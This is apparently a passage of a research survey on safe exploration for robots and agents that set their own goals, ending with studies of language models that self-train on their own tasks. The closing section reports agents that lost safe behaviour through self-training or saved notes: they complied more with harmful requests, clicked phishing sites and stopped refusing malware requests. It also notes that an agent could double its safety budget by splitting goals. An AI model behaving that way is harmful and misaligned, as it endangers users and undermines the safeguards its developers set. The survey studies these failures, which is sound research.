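SafeMDP tries to certify every place it can as safe, including places irrelevant to the task. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls the expansion in SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP adapts, "undirected". In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) directed the expansion by separating the choice of target from the safety check. An existing algorithm that does not account for safety, which they call the oracle, proposes a target, and a safety layer called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) checks it.

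If the target is already certified, the agent goes there. If not, GoOSE sends the agent to certified states where measurements would help determine whether the target can be certified, favouring those on a promising route to it. Eventually GoOSE either certifies the target or finds that it can't and asks the oracle for another.

GoOSE decides when to reject a target by using the upper bounds to track which states might still prove safe. Suppose the oracle proposes a target 5 metres from B. Before the measurement, B's upper bound of 1.1 allowed a value of 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 at the target, which is above the threshold. The measurement lowers the upper bound to 0.95, which allows only 0.45, below the threshold. GoOSE then rejects the target unless another state that may be safe could still certify it.

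On 800 random grid maps, GoOSE found a safe path with about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. On 64 routes across 16 Martian sites, it used 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP and had about 13% of the exploration cost. SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm, had an exploration cost below 1% of SafeMDP's, but it took five times as much computing time per step and could not guarantee finding a path where one existed. These tests did not need an oracle because the experimenters fixed each destination. Turchetta and colleagues used an oracle in a separate test, where the task was to find the highest point of a random function. GoOSE again did better than methods that treated mapping the safe region as an aim in itself.

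Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that starts without knowing the safety values or the rewards. It first enlarges its safe region by setting itself one temporary goal after another, which the paper calls "temporal goals", to find out what is safe. Each goal is the expander (a safe state that could reveal more safe states) whose safety is most uncertain, as measured by the gap between its safety bounds. In a second stage, the agent stops enlarging the region and maximises reward inside it.

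An agent that switches too late from certifying states as safe to seeking reward wastes time on states it doesn't need. Wachi and Sui's agent decides when to switch by planning with the highest plausible reward for every uncertified state that might be safe, and the lowest plausible reward for every certified state. If the best plan still stays within the certified region, the agent has no reason to enlarge that region. A more practical version weights each uncertified state by its probability of being safe, but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

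On another piece of Martian terrain, the methods earned these rewards, where 1 is the reward of an agent that knew everything from the start:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wachi and Sui, practical early switch | 0.81 |
| Wachi and Sui, early switch | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| Wachi and Sui, no early switch | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action, so the experiments compare only efficiency. The switching test also relies on a fixed reward. An agent that sets its own goals would have to repeat the test for each new goal, because a region large enough for one goal may be too small for the next.

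### Limits on accumulated cost

The algorithms so far forbid individual states. A constrained Markov decision process instead adds a cost function c to the usual model and limits the expected total cost of an episode:

maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here d is the safety budget. If each step in a hazardous area has a cost of 1 and d is 25, a robot may take an average of 25 such steps per episode. A robot that takes none in 19 episodes and 500 in the twentieth also meets the limit. That may be acceptable if the harm is scuffs and minor bumps, but not if it is injuries. A budget of zero removes this problem because costs can't be negative, so the average can be zero only if no episode has any cost.

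### Curiosity within a budget

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines a safety budget with a form of curiosity. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world, and a measure, σ, of the model's uncertainty in each situation. For a fixed number of episodes, its only reward is σ, and then it starts on the task. Like Bayesian surprise, σ should be largely unaffected by pure noise, because it measures only the uncertainty that more data could remove.

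Many models fit the data at any time. The agent looks for a policy that promises a lot of information under at least one plausible model and is safe under all of them:

maximise E[ Σ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to C(π, f′) ≤ d for every plausible model f′

C(π, f′) is the expected total cost of policy π if f′ is the true model. Suppose the budget is 25 and five plausible models predict that a policy will cost 10, 12, 14, 18 and 27. The average is 16.2, but the agent rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the budget. More data may rule out that model, which would allow the agent to use the policy. The safe region is now a set of policies instead of places, and it still grows as uncertainty shrinks.

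The proof assumes that the agent starts with some safe policies, that the world responds smoothly to its actions, and that it knows the cost function. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the safety limit in every episode, and the agent ends up with nearly the best policy it could safely have reached. This could take an enormous number of episodes, and the bound on that number grows at least 64-fold when the length of an episode doubles. The exact algorithm is also hard to run when states and actions are continuous, so the experiments used approximations.

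The experiments closest to the theory used simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with Gaussian processes as models. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the average model and OPAX, a curiosity-driven algorithm with no safety limit, both did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

Gaussian processes don't scale well to camera images, so for harder tasks the researchers used a group of neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. In the simulated Safety-Gym tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes while avoiding hazards. The safety limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. An untrained network can't predict danger, so every method first trained for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe broke the limit far less than three earlier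 algorithms, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

A real robot would have to do such a warm-up under close supervision or in a simulator. To imitate the use of a simulator, the researchers let the agent explore one simulated world for 300,000 steps and then changed its motors and the damping of the floor. ActSafe did not always stay safe after the change if they removed its pessimism or the optimisation method that helps it respect the budget. They did not test ActSafe on a physical robot.

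Curiosity helped the agent find rewards. In three Safety-Gym tasks that gave little reward before the agent reached the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the task reward, though ActSafe exceeded the safety limit once. The limit may have helped too. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough from a million steps of exploration to succeed, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. ActSafe had a smaller space to explore, which As and colleagues give as the reason.

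### Handing control to a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a single cautious policy at the start, which they train in a simulator or on recorded data. This policy is safe but performs poorly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a second, exploring policy act as long as

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the cautious policy from then on. Suppose the budget is 25 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If the agent has incurred a cost of 15 and Q is 8, the total is 23, so the exploring policy may act. If the cost so far rises to 18 and Q stays at 8, the total is 26, so the cautious policy takes over.

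The exploring policy trains in the agent's learned model of the world. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can collect more reward by itself. A bonus for uncertainty makes it explore at the same time, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate curiosity stage. ActSafe has such a stage, which Wendl and colleagues criticise because the agent explores behaviour unrelated to its task and may perform arbitrarily badly during it.

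They proved that, under smoothness assumptions like those for ActSafe, SOOPER stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also proved that the total reward it loses over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most √N times a term for how hard the world is to learn. If that term stayed constant, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would make the bound on total loss ten times larger and the bound on average loss per episode ten times smaller.

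SOOPER was compared on five simulated tasks with methods including SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods for learning under constraints. All the methods started with the same cautious policy, which came from a simulation with slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within its safety budget on every task, and on each one it matched or beat the other methods that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when it controlled a cart-pole from camera images, and when its cautious policy came from two million recorded steps.

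The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a spot behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Its cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and met its safety constraint throughout. This is better evidence than another simulation because the car had to cope with delays in its motors and position measurements. But the test covered only one task, and the constraint limited the average penalty for unsafe behaviour, so the car could still have hit a tyre while meeting it. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without a reset after each episode for future work.

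### Putting a goal-setting agent on top

GoOSE looks the easiest to adapt, because a program that selects goals could replace the oracle, though Turchetta and colleagues did not test this. The safety proof doesn't depend on how the oracle picks its targets, so the program could choose them by novelty, learning progress or chance. If the program kept changing its goal, GoOSE would have to investigate more of the environment and would lose much of its advantage over SafeMDP. But the number of safety measurements would still be limited, because the proof covers certifying everything that can be reached safely. The replacement would be simplest for goals that are single states, such as a point for a gripper to reach.

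ActSafe's curiosity stage may suit a goal-setting agent better than an agent with one task. It produces a model of the world that isn't tied to any task, and in the pendulum experiment the agent used this model to plan for a reward it had not pursued while exploring. One model could therefore serve many goals. SOOPER's takeover rule would also work with any goal, since it depends only on costs. But for each goal, the agent would need to recalculate its estimate of how much reward the cautious policy would collect.

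Budgets per episode create a new problem if the agent decides when an episode ends. With a budget of 25 for each attempt at a goal, an agent that makes 40 attempts a day has a daily budget of 1,000. It could double that by splitting each goal into two smaller ones. A designer could prevent this by setting the budget per hour or per day.

A harder problem is that all these methods need people to choose a safety signal in advance. A rover can measure slopes, and a household robot could measure how hard it presses on a glass. But a force sensor would not detect spilled water or a frightened child, and the designer has to choose the signals before knowing what goals the agent will invent. For the methods that certify states, the signal must also change before any harm occurs, which rules out a detector that switches from 1 to 0 only when a glass breaks.

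The assumption that safety changes gradually can also fail. Suppose an open stairwell is 2 metres from state A in the earlier example. Safety drops abruptly at its edge, but the rule allows for a change of at most 0.1 per metre, so it certifies everything within 3 metres of A as safe, including the stairwell. Measuring the flat floor around A would not reveal the mistake. The designer could allow for a change of 1 per metre, but the rule would then certify only the area within 30 centimetres of A, and exploration would be much slower.

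A new goal can make a familiar place dangerous. If the state records only the robot's position, the agent will treat the kitchen as equally safe whether it is carrying nothing or a pan of hot oil. The designer could add the carried object to the state, but would then have to decide how far apart "carrying nothing" and "carrying oil" are. If the distance is small, the agent will certify movements with the oil because they were safe with empty hands. If it is large, the agent can't use what it has learned to certify any movement with the oil, and people will have to supply a new safe starting point for that goal.

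## Experiments with agents that practise many goals safely

Many dangers are the same whatever a robot is trying to do, though some depend on its goal. A drone that tips too far will crash wherever it was heading. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, used this to protect an agent that practises many goals. They first trained a safety policy, a separate controller that ignores goals and only keeps the agent out of danger. They then froze it and let a goal-conditioned policy learn by trial and error, with the safety policy ready to take over. They compare the agent to a hiker, who can cross unknown terrain because the skill of not falling works almost anywhere.

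### How the agent measures danger

One of their two tests used a simulated cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts more than about 23 degrees. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the pole is nearly upright, the cart is nearly still and the end of the track is not too close. Otherwise it earns 0. If it needs T steps to reach such a state and then stays there, its total discounted reward is

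γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … = γᵀ / (1 − γ)

A critic, a network that predicts future reward, therefore also predicts the time to safety. The experiments set γ to 0.99, so a predicted total reward of 74 corresponds to about 30 steps to safety, and 49.5 corresponds to about 70.

This critic is unreliable close to failure. The agent might need 40 steps to recover from one state, while recovery from the state next to it is impossible. Neural networks produce smooth functions, so the estimate for the hopeless state comes out too close to the estimate for its neighbour. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore added a second critic, which predicts how close the agent will come to failure. It uses a measure h that is −1 in the middle of the permitted range, 0 at the edge and positive beyond it. If several variables have limits, h takes the value of whichever is nearest its limit. The second critic, R,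 learns to match

(1 − γ) · h(s′) + γ · max( h(s′), R(s′, a′) )

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the safety policy's action there. In an ordinary sum of costs, a long safe stretch can make up for one moment of failure. The maximum prevents this.

Both critics predict a spread of possible outcomes, and the agent acts on the average of the worst 10%. Suppose 20 recovery times are equally likely, and 18 of them are 25 steps, one is 90 and one is 110. The average of all 20 is 32.5 steps, but the average of the worst 10% is 100.

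### One switch to safety and back

At every step both policies propose an action, and the agent carries out one. The switching rule has two thresholds, set to 70 and 30 steps in the main cart-pole test. The safety policy takes over when its worst-case recovery time exceeds 70 steps. It hands control back when the recovery time would be no more than 30 steps even after the goal policy's next action. If the second critic predicts that h will rise above −0.1, the rule sets the recovery time to 500 steps, which triggers an immediate takeover.

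Suppose the goal is a point 1.5 metres to the right. The goal policy accelerates and the pole starts to lean. The worst-case recovery time climbs from 40 steps to 58 and then to 73, so the safety policy takes over, brakes the cart and rights the pole. The recovery time soon falls to 50. With a single threshold of 70, the goal policy would already be back in control and might quickly push the recovery time above 70 again. With two thresholds, the safety policy keeps control until the recovery time reaches 30, so the goal policy restarts from a more stable state. A thermostat also uses two thresholds, to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

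The goal policy learns from every step, including those the safety policy chose. The safety policy chooses most of the steps early in training, because the untrained goal policy acts almost at random and keeps triggering takeovers. A policy that learns mostly from another policy's steps tends to overrate actions it has seldom tried. To counter this, the researchers gave the goal policy 50 critics on the cart-pole task and used their lowest estimate.

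### Mistakes made and goals reached

The second test used a simulated Skydio X2 drone, which had to fly to points in a box without leaving its permitted space or tilting more than 30 degrees. Both the cart-pole and the drone are unstable, so acting randomly or doing nothing leads to failure. On the cart-pole, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for two million steps each and used each one in three runs of 500,000 steps, for a total of 12 runs. On the drone, they trained three safety policies for 2.5 million steps each and used each one in three runs of a million steps, for a total of nine.

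The worst cart-pole run had 27 mistakes and the worst drone run had seven. Some runs had none. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so each cart-pole run had at least 1,000 episodes and each drone run at least 2,000. The worst runs therefore failed in at most 2.7% of cart-pole episodes and 0.35% of drone episodes. A standard goal-conditioned agent with no protection made far more mistakes in both tests. The researchers did not compare their method with other safe-exploration methods.

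Protection lowered the agent's success on the cart-pole, where it reached about 70% of its goals, against 98% for the unprotected agent. On the drone, the two had almost the same success, although the protected agent's results varied more between runs. The protected cart-pole agent did worst with goals near the ends of the track, partly because the farthest goals lay where the safety policy had to intervene. Goals could lie up to 2.16 metres from the centre, and for the cart's position, h reaches −0.1 at that same distance (0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 metres).

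The choice of thresholds mattered a great deal on the cart-pole:

| Takeover and hand-back thresholds | Mistakes | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 and 30 steps | At most 27 in a run | About 70% |
| 70 and 70 steps | Far more | More |

On the drone, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them made control less stable. A designer would therefore have to tune the thresholds for each machine. On a physical robot, the designer would discover that a pair of thresholds was too loose only when the robot failed.

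The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When the switching rule used only closeness to failure and ignored recovery time, the agent became far less safe. On the cart-pole, the agent did best when the second critic helped both to train the safety policy and to decide when to switch. On the drone, using the critic only for switching led to the fewest mistakes, with seven in the worst run compared with ten when it was used for both. Using it for both let the drone reach many more goals, and the researchers recommend this as the default.

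### Why the cart-pole agent still failed

Every cart-pole mistake in the main test happened while the safety policy was in control, because the switching rule had triggered too late for that policy to recover. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on which of the four safety policies the agent had. The agent made no mistakes in any of the three runs with one of them, but more than 25 with another.

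In a typical failure, the critics disagreed sharply just before the end, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. This is a form of distributional shift. When trained alone, the safety policy moves to calm states and stays there, but a goal policy drives the cart to places the safety policy seldom visited. As future work, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between critics as a sign of danger, or continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

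An agent that chose its own goals could make this problem better or worse. In these experiments the program, not the agent, picked each goal at random, with every position equally likely. Colas and colleagues point out that researchers can often make such an agent autotelic by moving goal generation inside it. If the converted agent chose goals by learning progress, it would probably stop choosing goals that the safety policy always blocks, since its success rate on them would stay at zero. If it chose goals for novelty, it would keep returning to the ends of the track, where it had spent the least time.

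The results also depend on two kinds of help that a household robot might not have. First, people defined failure in advance, using a few quantities the agent could measure exactly, and the drone had no furniture or people to hit. Second, the safety policy trained in a simulator that could start it in any state, including one where the pole was already falling. The later phase used the same simulated physics, so the experiments don't show how well a safety policy trained in simulation would work on a real machine.

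### Learning to undo

An older method needs no separate training phase. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together from scratch. A forward policy attempts a task, and a reset policy then tries to put everything back as it was. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the reset policy's critic estimates the chance that a reset will work. The agent checks this estimate for each action the forward policy is about to take, and if it is too low, the reset policy takes over. The cart-pole agent's takeover rule, by contrast, considers only the safety policy's next action, so it could allow a forward step that makes recovery much harder.

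As the reset policy improves, the agent can go farther from its starting state, much as SafeMDP enlarges its safe region. But early in training, the reset policy can't reliably predict which actions it can't undo, so people still sometimes have to reset the agent by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues counted these manual resets. In a small grid world, raising the required score from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as one trained in the usual way, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

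In another grid world, the agent could finish its task at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The forward policy did not favour either, but the reset policy kept stopping the agent from reaching the inescapable one. A goal-setting agent could use the same check to reject irreversible goals that nobody had listed, though it would also reject harmless ones such as breaking an egg.

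The automated teacher in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* also relies on resets, but it chooses among several reset controllers. It works with one student after another and learns when to use each controller. It doesn't need to know how the environment works or how to do the student's task well.

### Building safety into the reward for new skills

Skill-discovery methods give the agent no goals at all and reward it for developing behaviours that differ from one another. A code, z, tells the policy which skill to perform, and the agent earns more when an observer could easily work out z from its movements. The reward often favours large, fast movements, which can be dangerous. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, added a critic that estimates the chance of a future failure. The policy then maximises

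Q_skill − λ · (Q_safe − ε)

where Q_skill is the expected reward for distinct skills, Q_safe is the estimated chance of failure and ε is the chance that the designer accepts. The weight λ grows while the estimate is above ε.

The method was tested on a simulated two-armed robot and a box. An episode counted as unsafe if the robot met a contact force of 100 newtons or more, moved a hand faster than two metres per second, pushed the box out of reach, or broke either of two limits on its joints. The robot practised random sequences of three skills, because a skill that is safe alone may be unsafe after another. In sequences longer than those in training, the share of safe episodes fell gradually but stayed above 90%.

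The robot then learned to turn and move the box by choosing among its skills. It learned faster and more safely with the safe skills than when starting from scratch with a safety critic. With skills discovered without the critic, almost every episode was unsafe. Kim and colleagues suspect that the limits helped by leaving the robot fewer behaviours to search through. But the penalty only discourages unsafe behaviour during skill discovery, and nothing overrides the robot's actions to prevent it. The limits can also exclude useful skills. Kim and colleagues note that the rule about keeping the box within reach might not suit a robot that has to throw things.

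People can also judge behaviour as they see it, which doesn't require a complete list of dangers. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, had a person compare two short recordings and pick the better one. A network learns a reward that predicts these choices, and the agent maximises

α · r_human + r_variety

where α sets how much the person's judgement counts. They tested this in a simulated room with four hazardous areas. After discovering skills, the agent used them to reach 1,000 random goals, with no information about the hazards during this second task:

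| Method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variety alone | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and human preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Human preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences to the reward cut the cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. But the agent still entered hazardous areas, and reducing the cost further came with many more missed goals. The method also sets α to 0 for the first part of training, because an untrained agent's movements give a person little to compare, so the agent gets no guidance from preferences when it knows least about what is dangerous.

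With only 40 comparisons as feedback, the agent learned skills about as unsafe as those it learned without guidance. Most of the feedback came from a program standing in for a person, but the method worked about as well in a test with 1,400 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in an hour.

The same experiments included an earlier method that used preferences to choose goals but not to judge how the agent reached them. The method found varied, safe goals, but the simulated agent crossed hazardous areas to reach some of them. The same problem remained after the designer deleted the glass-throwing goal.

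Comparing recordings becomes inefficient when an agent has many kinds of skill. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person instead labels each recording, for example as "running", "kicking" or "irrelevant". With C kinds of behaviour, the chance that one comparison gives information about a relevant kind is proportional to 1/C, while the chance for a label doesn't depend on C. The labels work less well as a safety signal, because "irrelevant" can cover both a harmless arm wave and a dangerous fall.

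Other researchers guide skill discovery with expert demonstrations. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that demonstrations are hard to obtain, so agents usually get few and learn less varied skills. In their 2026 paper, they add that guidance fixed before training, whether demonstrations or safety limits, can't adapt to situations nobody foresaw.

### A physical robot that picks its own targets

All the experiments described so far took place in simulation. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with an algorithm called URSA. They define a skill as the average of certain features over time, such as the share of time that each foot is on the ground. The robot stores up to 4,096 examples of features from its own experience and picks a new target near one of them every 250 steps (12.5 seconds),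 or about 1,440 targets in the five hours of training.

URSA protects the robot in two ways. It stores an example only if the robot was in a safe state at the time, which the researchers defined mainly as being upright. A critic also predicts the future cost of each skill, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 determines how much that prediction matters. In simplified form, the policy maximises

(1 − λ) · (performance of the skill) − λ · (predicted cost)

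When the predicted cost is too high, λ moves toward 1 and the policy concentrates on safety.

Neither safeguard guarantees that the robot stays upright. A target near a safe example may be unsafe, and the store is empty at first, so the earliest targets are random. The critic also needs experience before it can predict a fall. Grillotti and colleagues mainly measured how varied and useful the skills were, not how often the robot fell while learning them. When they disabled joints or whole legs, the robot tried skills from its store. In three of five cases, it did better than a robot trained on a single way of walking, but they ran only two trials of this test.

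This robot comes closer to setting its own goals than the race car that Wendl and colleagues trained, because it kept choosing new targets while the car had only one destination. But it still earned an external reward for moving forward steadily, and people had to bring it back whenever it left its training area. Grillotti and colleagues would like future versions to learn safety limits from data and to favour the skills that the robot can improve most.

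### Ordering practice by safety

Koprulu and colleagues' curriculum searches for safe goals first, then for rewarding ones. In the first search, it keeps goals on which the agent's cost is no higher than the median of those already stored, and proposes new goals near them. The researchers also tried a version of the older curriculum that considered only cost. In the maze, this version had no more violations than theirs, but its success varied widely between runs. In the box-pushing task, violations were highest when they removed both searches from their curriculum.

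Even the full method gives no guarantee, and if the first goals are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find better ones. In the car task, the final agent failed at some goals just beyond the hazardous area, much as the cart-pole agent missed goals near the ends of its track.

Another kind of curriculum changes the constraint instead of the goal. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, start with a loose constraint and gradually tighten it until the agent can meet the strict version that will apply in use. This makes sense when breaking the constraint in training does no harm, as in their work on shortening the written reasoning of language models. It would be a poor way to teach a robot not to break glasses, because the constraint would be loosest while the robot was still unskilled. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement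 Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that creates and orders training scenarios to improve a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

### Where each method intervenes

A designer can make an agent with many goals safer by restricting which goals it may pursue, overriding its actions, changing its reward or changing the order of its training. In the table, "reward" includes any cost or penalty that shapes what the policy learns.

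| Method | Goal selection | Action selection | Reward | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | | Yes | | |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | | Yes | | |
| *Curriculum Induction* | | Yes | | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | | | Yes | |
| Hussonnois and colleagues, 2025 | | | Yes | |
| Grillotti and colleagues | Yes | | Yes | |
| Koprulu and colleagues | | | Yes | Yes |

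Only methods that override actions can stop a dangerous movement the policy has already chosen. A reward penalty works after the agent has experienced the danger or something like it. Changing the order of training postpones dangerous goals but doesn't remove them if they are among the final goals.

These experiments combined safety measures in three ways. Grillotti and colleagues restricted both the targets and the reward, Koprulu and colleagues combined an ordered curriculum with a penalty for cost, and the automated teacher changed its interventions as its students improved. None of the experiments combined a filter on goals with a controller that overrides actions, which is what the glass-throwing robot needed. An agent with both could record how often the controller interrupts each goal and stop choosing the goals it interrupts most, although the agent might also drop some harmless goals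 that lie close to danger.

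## Experiments with language models that write their own training tasks

Language models that write their own tasks can choose from far more goals than the robots in the earlier experiments. They may also have more safe behavior to lose, because developers often train them to refuse harmful requests and further training can weaken that tendency. In the experiments below, a system writes training tasks, attempts them, receives a score, updates itself, and then starts again with new tasks.

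### How the loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write coding problems and to solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The model has to work out one of the three from the others. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes new ones that differ from them.
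2. The system runs each proposed program in Python. It discards programs that fail, that look unsafe to run, or that give different outputs on different runs.
3. The model attempts each remaining problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. The model earns one reward for writing the problem and another for solving it, and both rewards update the same network.

A correct answer earns 1. The reward for writing a problem depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

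r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times. A problem that it solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one that it solves four times gets 0.5, and one that it always or never solves gets 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems the model nearly always gets wrong, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Like the rule of picking goals of middling difficulty, it can also keep rewarding a problem that the model solves half the time by chance.

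The method still produced capable models. The best one scored an average of 1.8 points higher on mathematics and coding tests than earlier models trained on human-written problems.

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the training loop among three models. An acting model operates unfamiliar software with a mouse and keyboard. A judge model reviews the whole attempt and labels each step as right or wrong. A third model reads the judge's reports, adds to a guidebook about the software, and writes harder tasks for the next phase. When the judge labels a step as right, the acting model earns up to one point for repeating that type of action and up to one more for precision, such as clicking close to the same spot. When the judge labels a step as wrong, training makes the acting model less likely to repeat it. On five programs, the success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

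| | Absolute Zero | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | The model in training | A separate language model |
| Who attempts them | The model in training | The acting model |
| Who judges success | Python | A separate model that the researchers trained |
| Who set the reward formula | The researchers | The researchers |

The Absolute Zero model chooses its own goals, though only from problems that Python can check. In SEAgent, another model gives the acting model each task, so only the system as a whole sets its own goals. Both reward formulas reward completing tasks, but neither includes a penalty for doing harm or a bonus for declining to do it.

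### Safety scores before and after self-training

Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that a version of their system built on Llama 3.1 8B sometimes produced worrying chains of reasoning, and they called this an "uh-oh moment". Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems systematically in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful change in an agent that improves itself through its own experience.

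The researchers gave four models the same harmful requests before and after Absolute Zero self-training. HarmBench contains 400 requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. For these three benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after self-training. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious software, and its column shows the percentage that the model refused.

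| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. A few of the drops could be due to chance. For example, the smaller general model gave 18 fewer safe answers out of 400 on HarmBench. SALAD-Bench has enough requests to rule out chance, and every model's score on it fell by between 5.7 and 9.4 points. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety drifted downward throughout, although the self-written problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

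SEAgent was evaluated on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a test of computer-using agents. The share of cases in which the agent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Giving the ten scenarios equal weight makes the second figure 53.3%, so the result doesn't depend much on the averaging method. Individual scenarios had few cases, and their rates changed erratically. The rate for phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while the rate for tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

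Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on planning tasks in environments that language models generated. Its safety score fell too.

### Whether writing the tasks is to blame

These tests compare each model with its own earlier version, so they show that safety fell during self-training but not that self-written tasks caused the drop. Ordinary training may also reduce safety. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work that, according to its title, found that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to".

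A direct test would train three copies of one model for the same length of time, with the same reward for correct answers. The first copy would write its own problems, the second would train on problems that people wrote, and the third would train on the problems that the first had written. If the first two became less safe to the same degree, the likely cause would be rewarding only correct answers, not who wrote the problems. Comparing the first and third copies would separate the effect of choosing problems from the effect of the problems themselves.

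The safety results are also hard to interpret because all four Absolute Zero models began as base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the usual later training in following instructions and refusing harmful ones. The base models may have seemed safe partly because they answered poorly. On HEx-PHI, for example, a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and every score below 5 counts as safe, even when the answer is too vague to help anyone. A base model that gets better at answering questions can therefore score as less safe without becoming less cautious.

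RedCode-Gen is a better guide because it counts only clear refusals, not useless code. The smaller coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards. So a base model can have some tendency to refuse, presumably from examples in its training text, and can lose it during self-training. But this loss is weak evidence of how well deliberate safety training would survive.

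SEAgent gives clearer evidence that an agent can lose safe behavior through self-training. Before self-training, the agent refused some harmful instructions outright and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it followed those instructions and clicked on the sites. It had also become three times as successful at using software, and a more capable agent will complete more unsafe tasks even if it is no more willing to try them. But Shao and colleagues measured how often the agent intended something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and that rate rose in most scenarios, so greater skill can't explain the whole change.

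Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a better-controlled experiment, though with assigned tasks and networks that never changed. Their agents completed harmless tasks, saved notes about them, and read the three most relevant notes before each new task. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. With seven language models and three benchmarks, the agents complied more often in every case after saving notes in this way. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of web-browsing agents, the results for two of the models were:

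| Model | Complied without notes | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |

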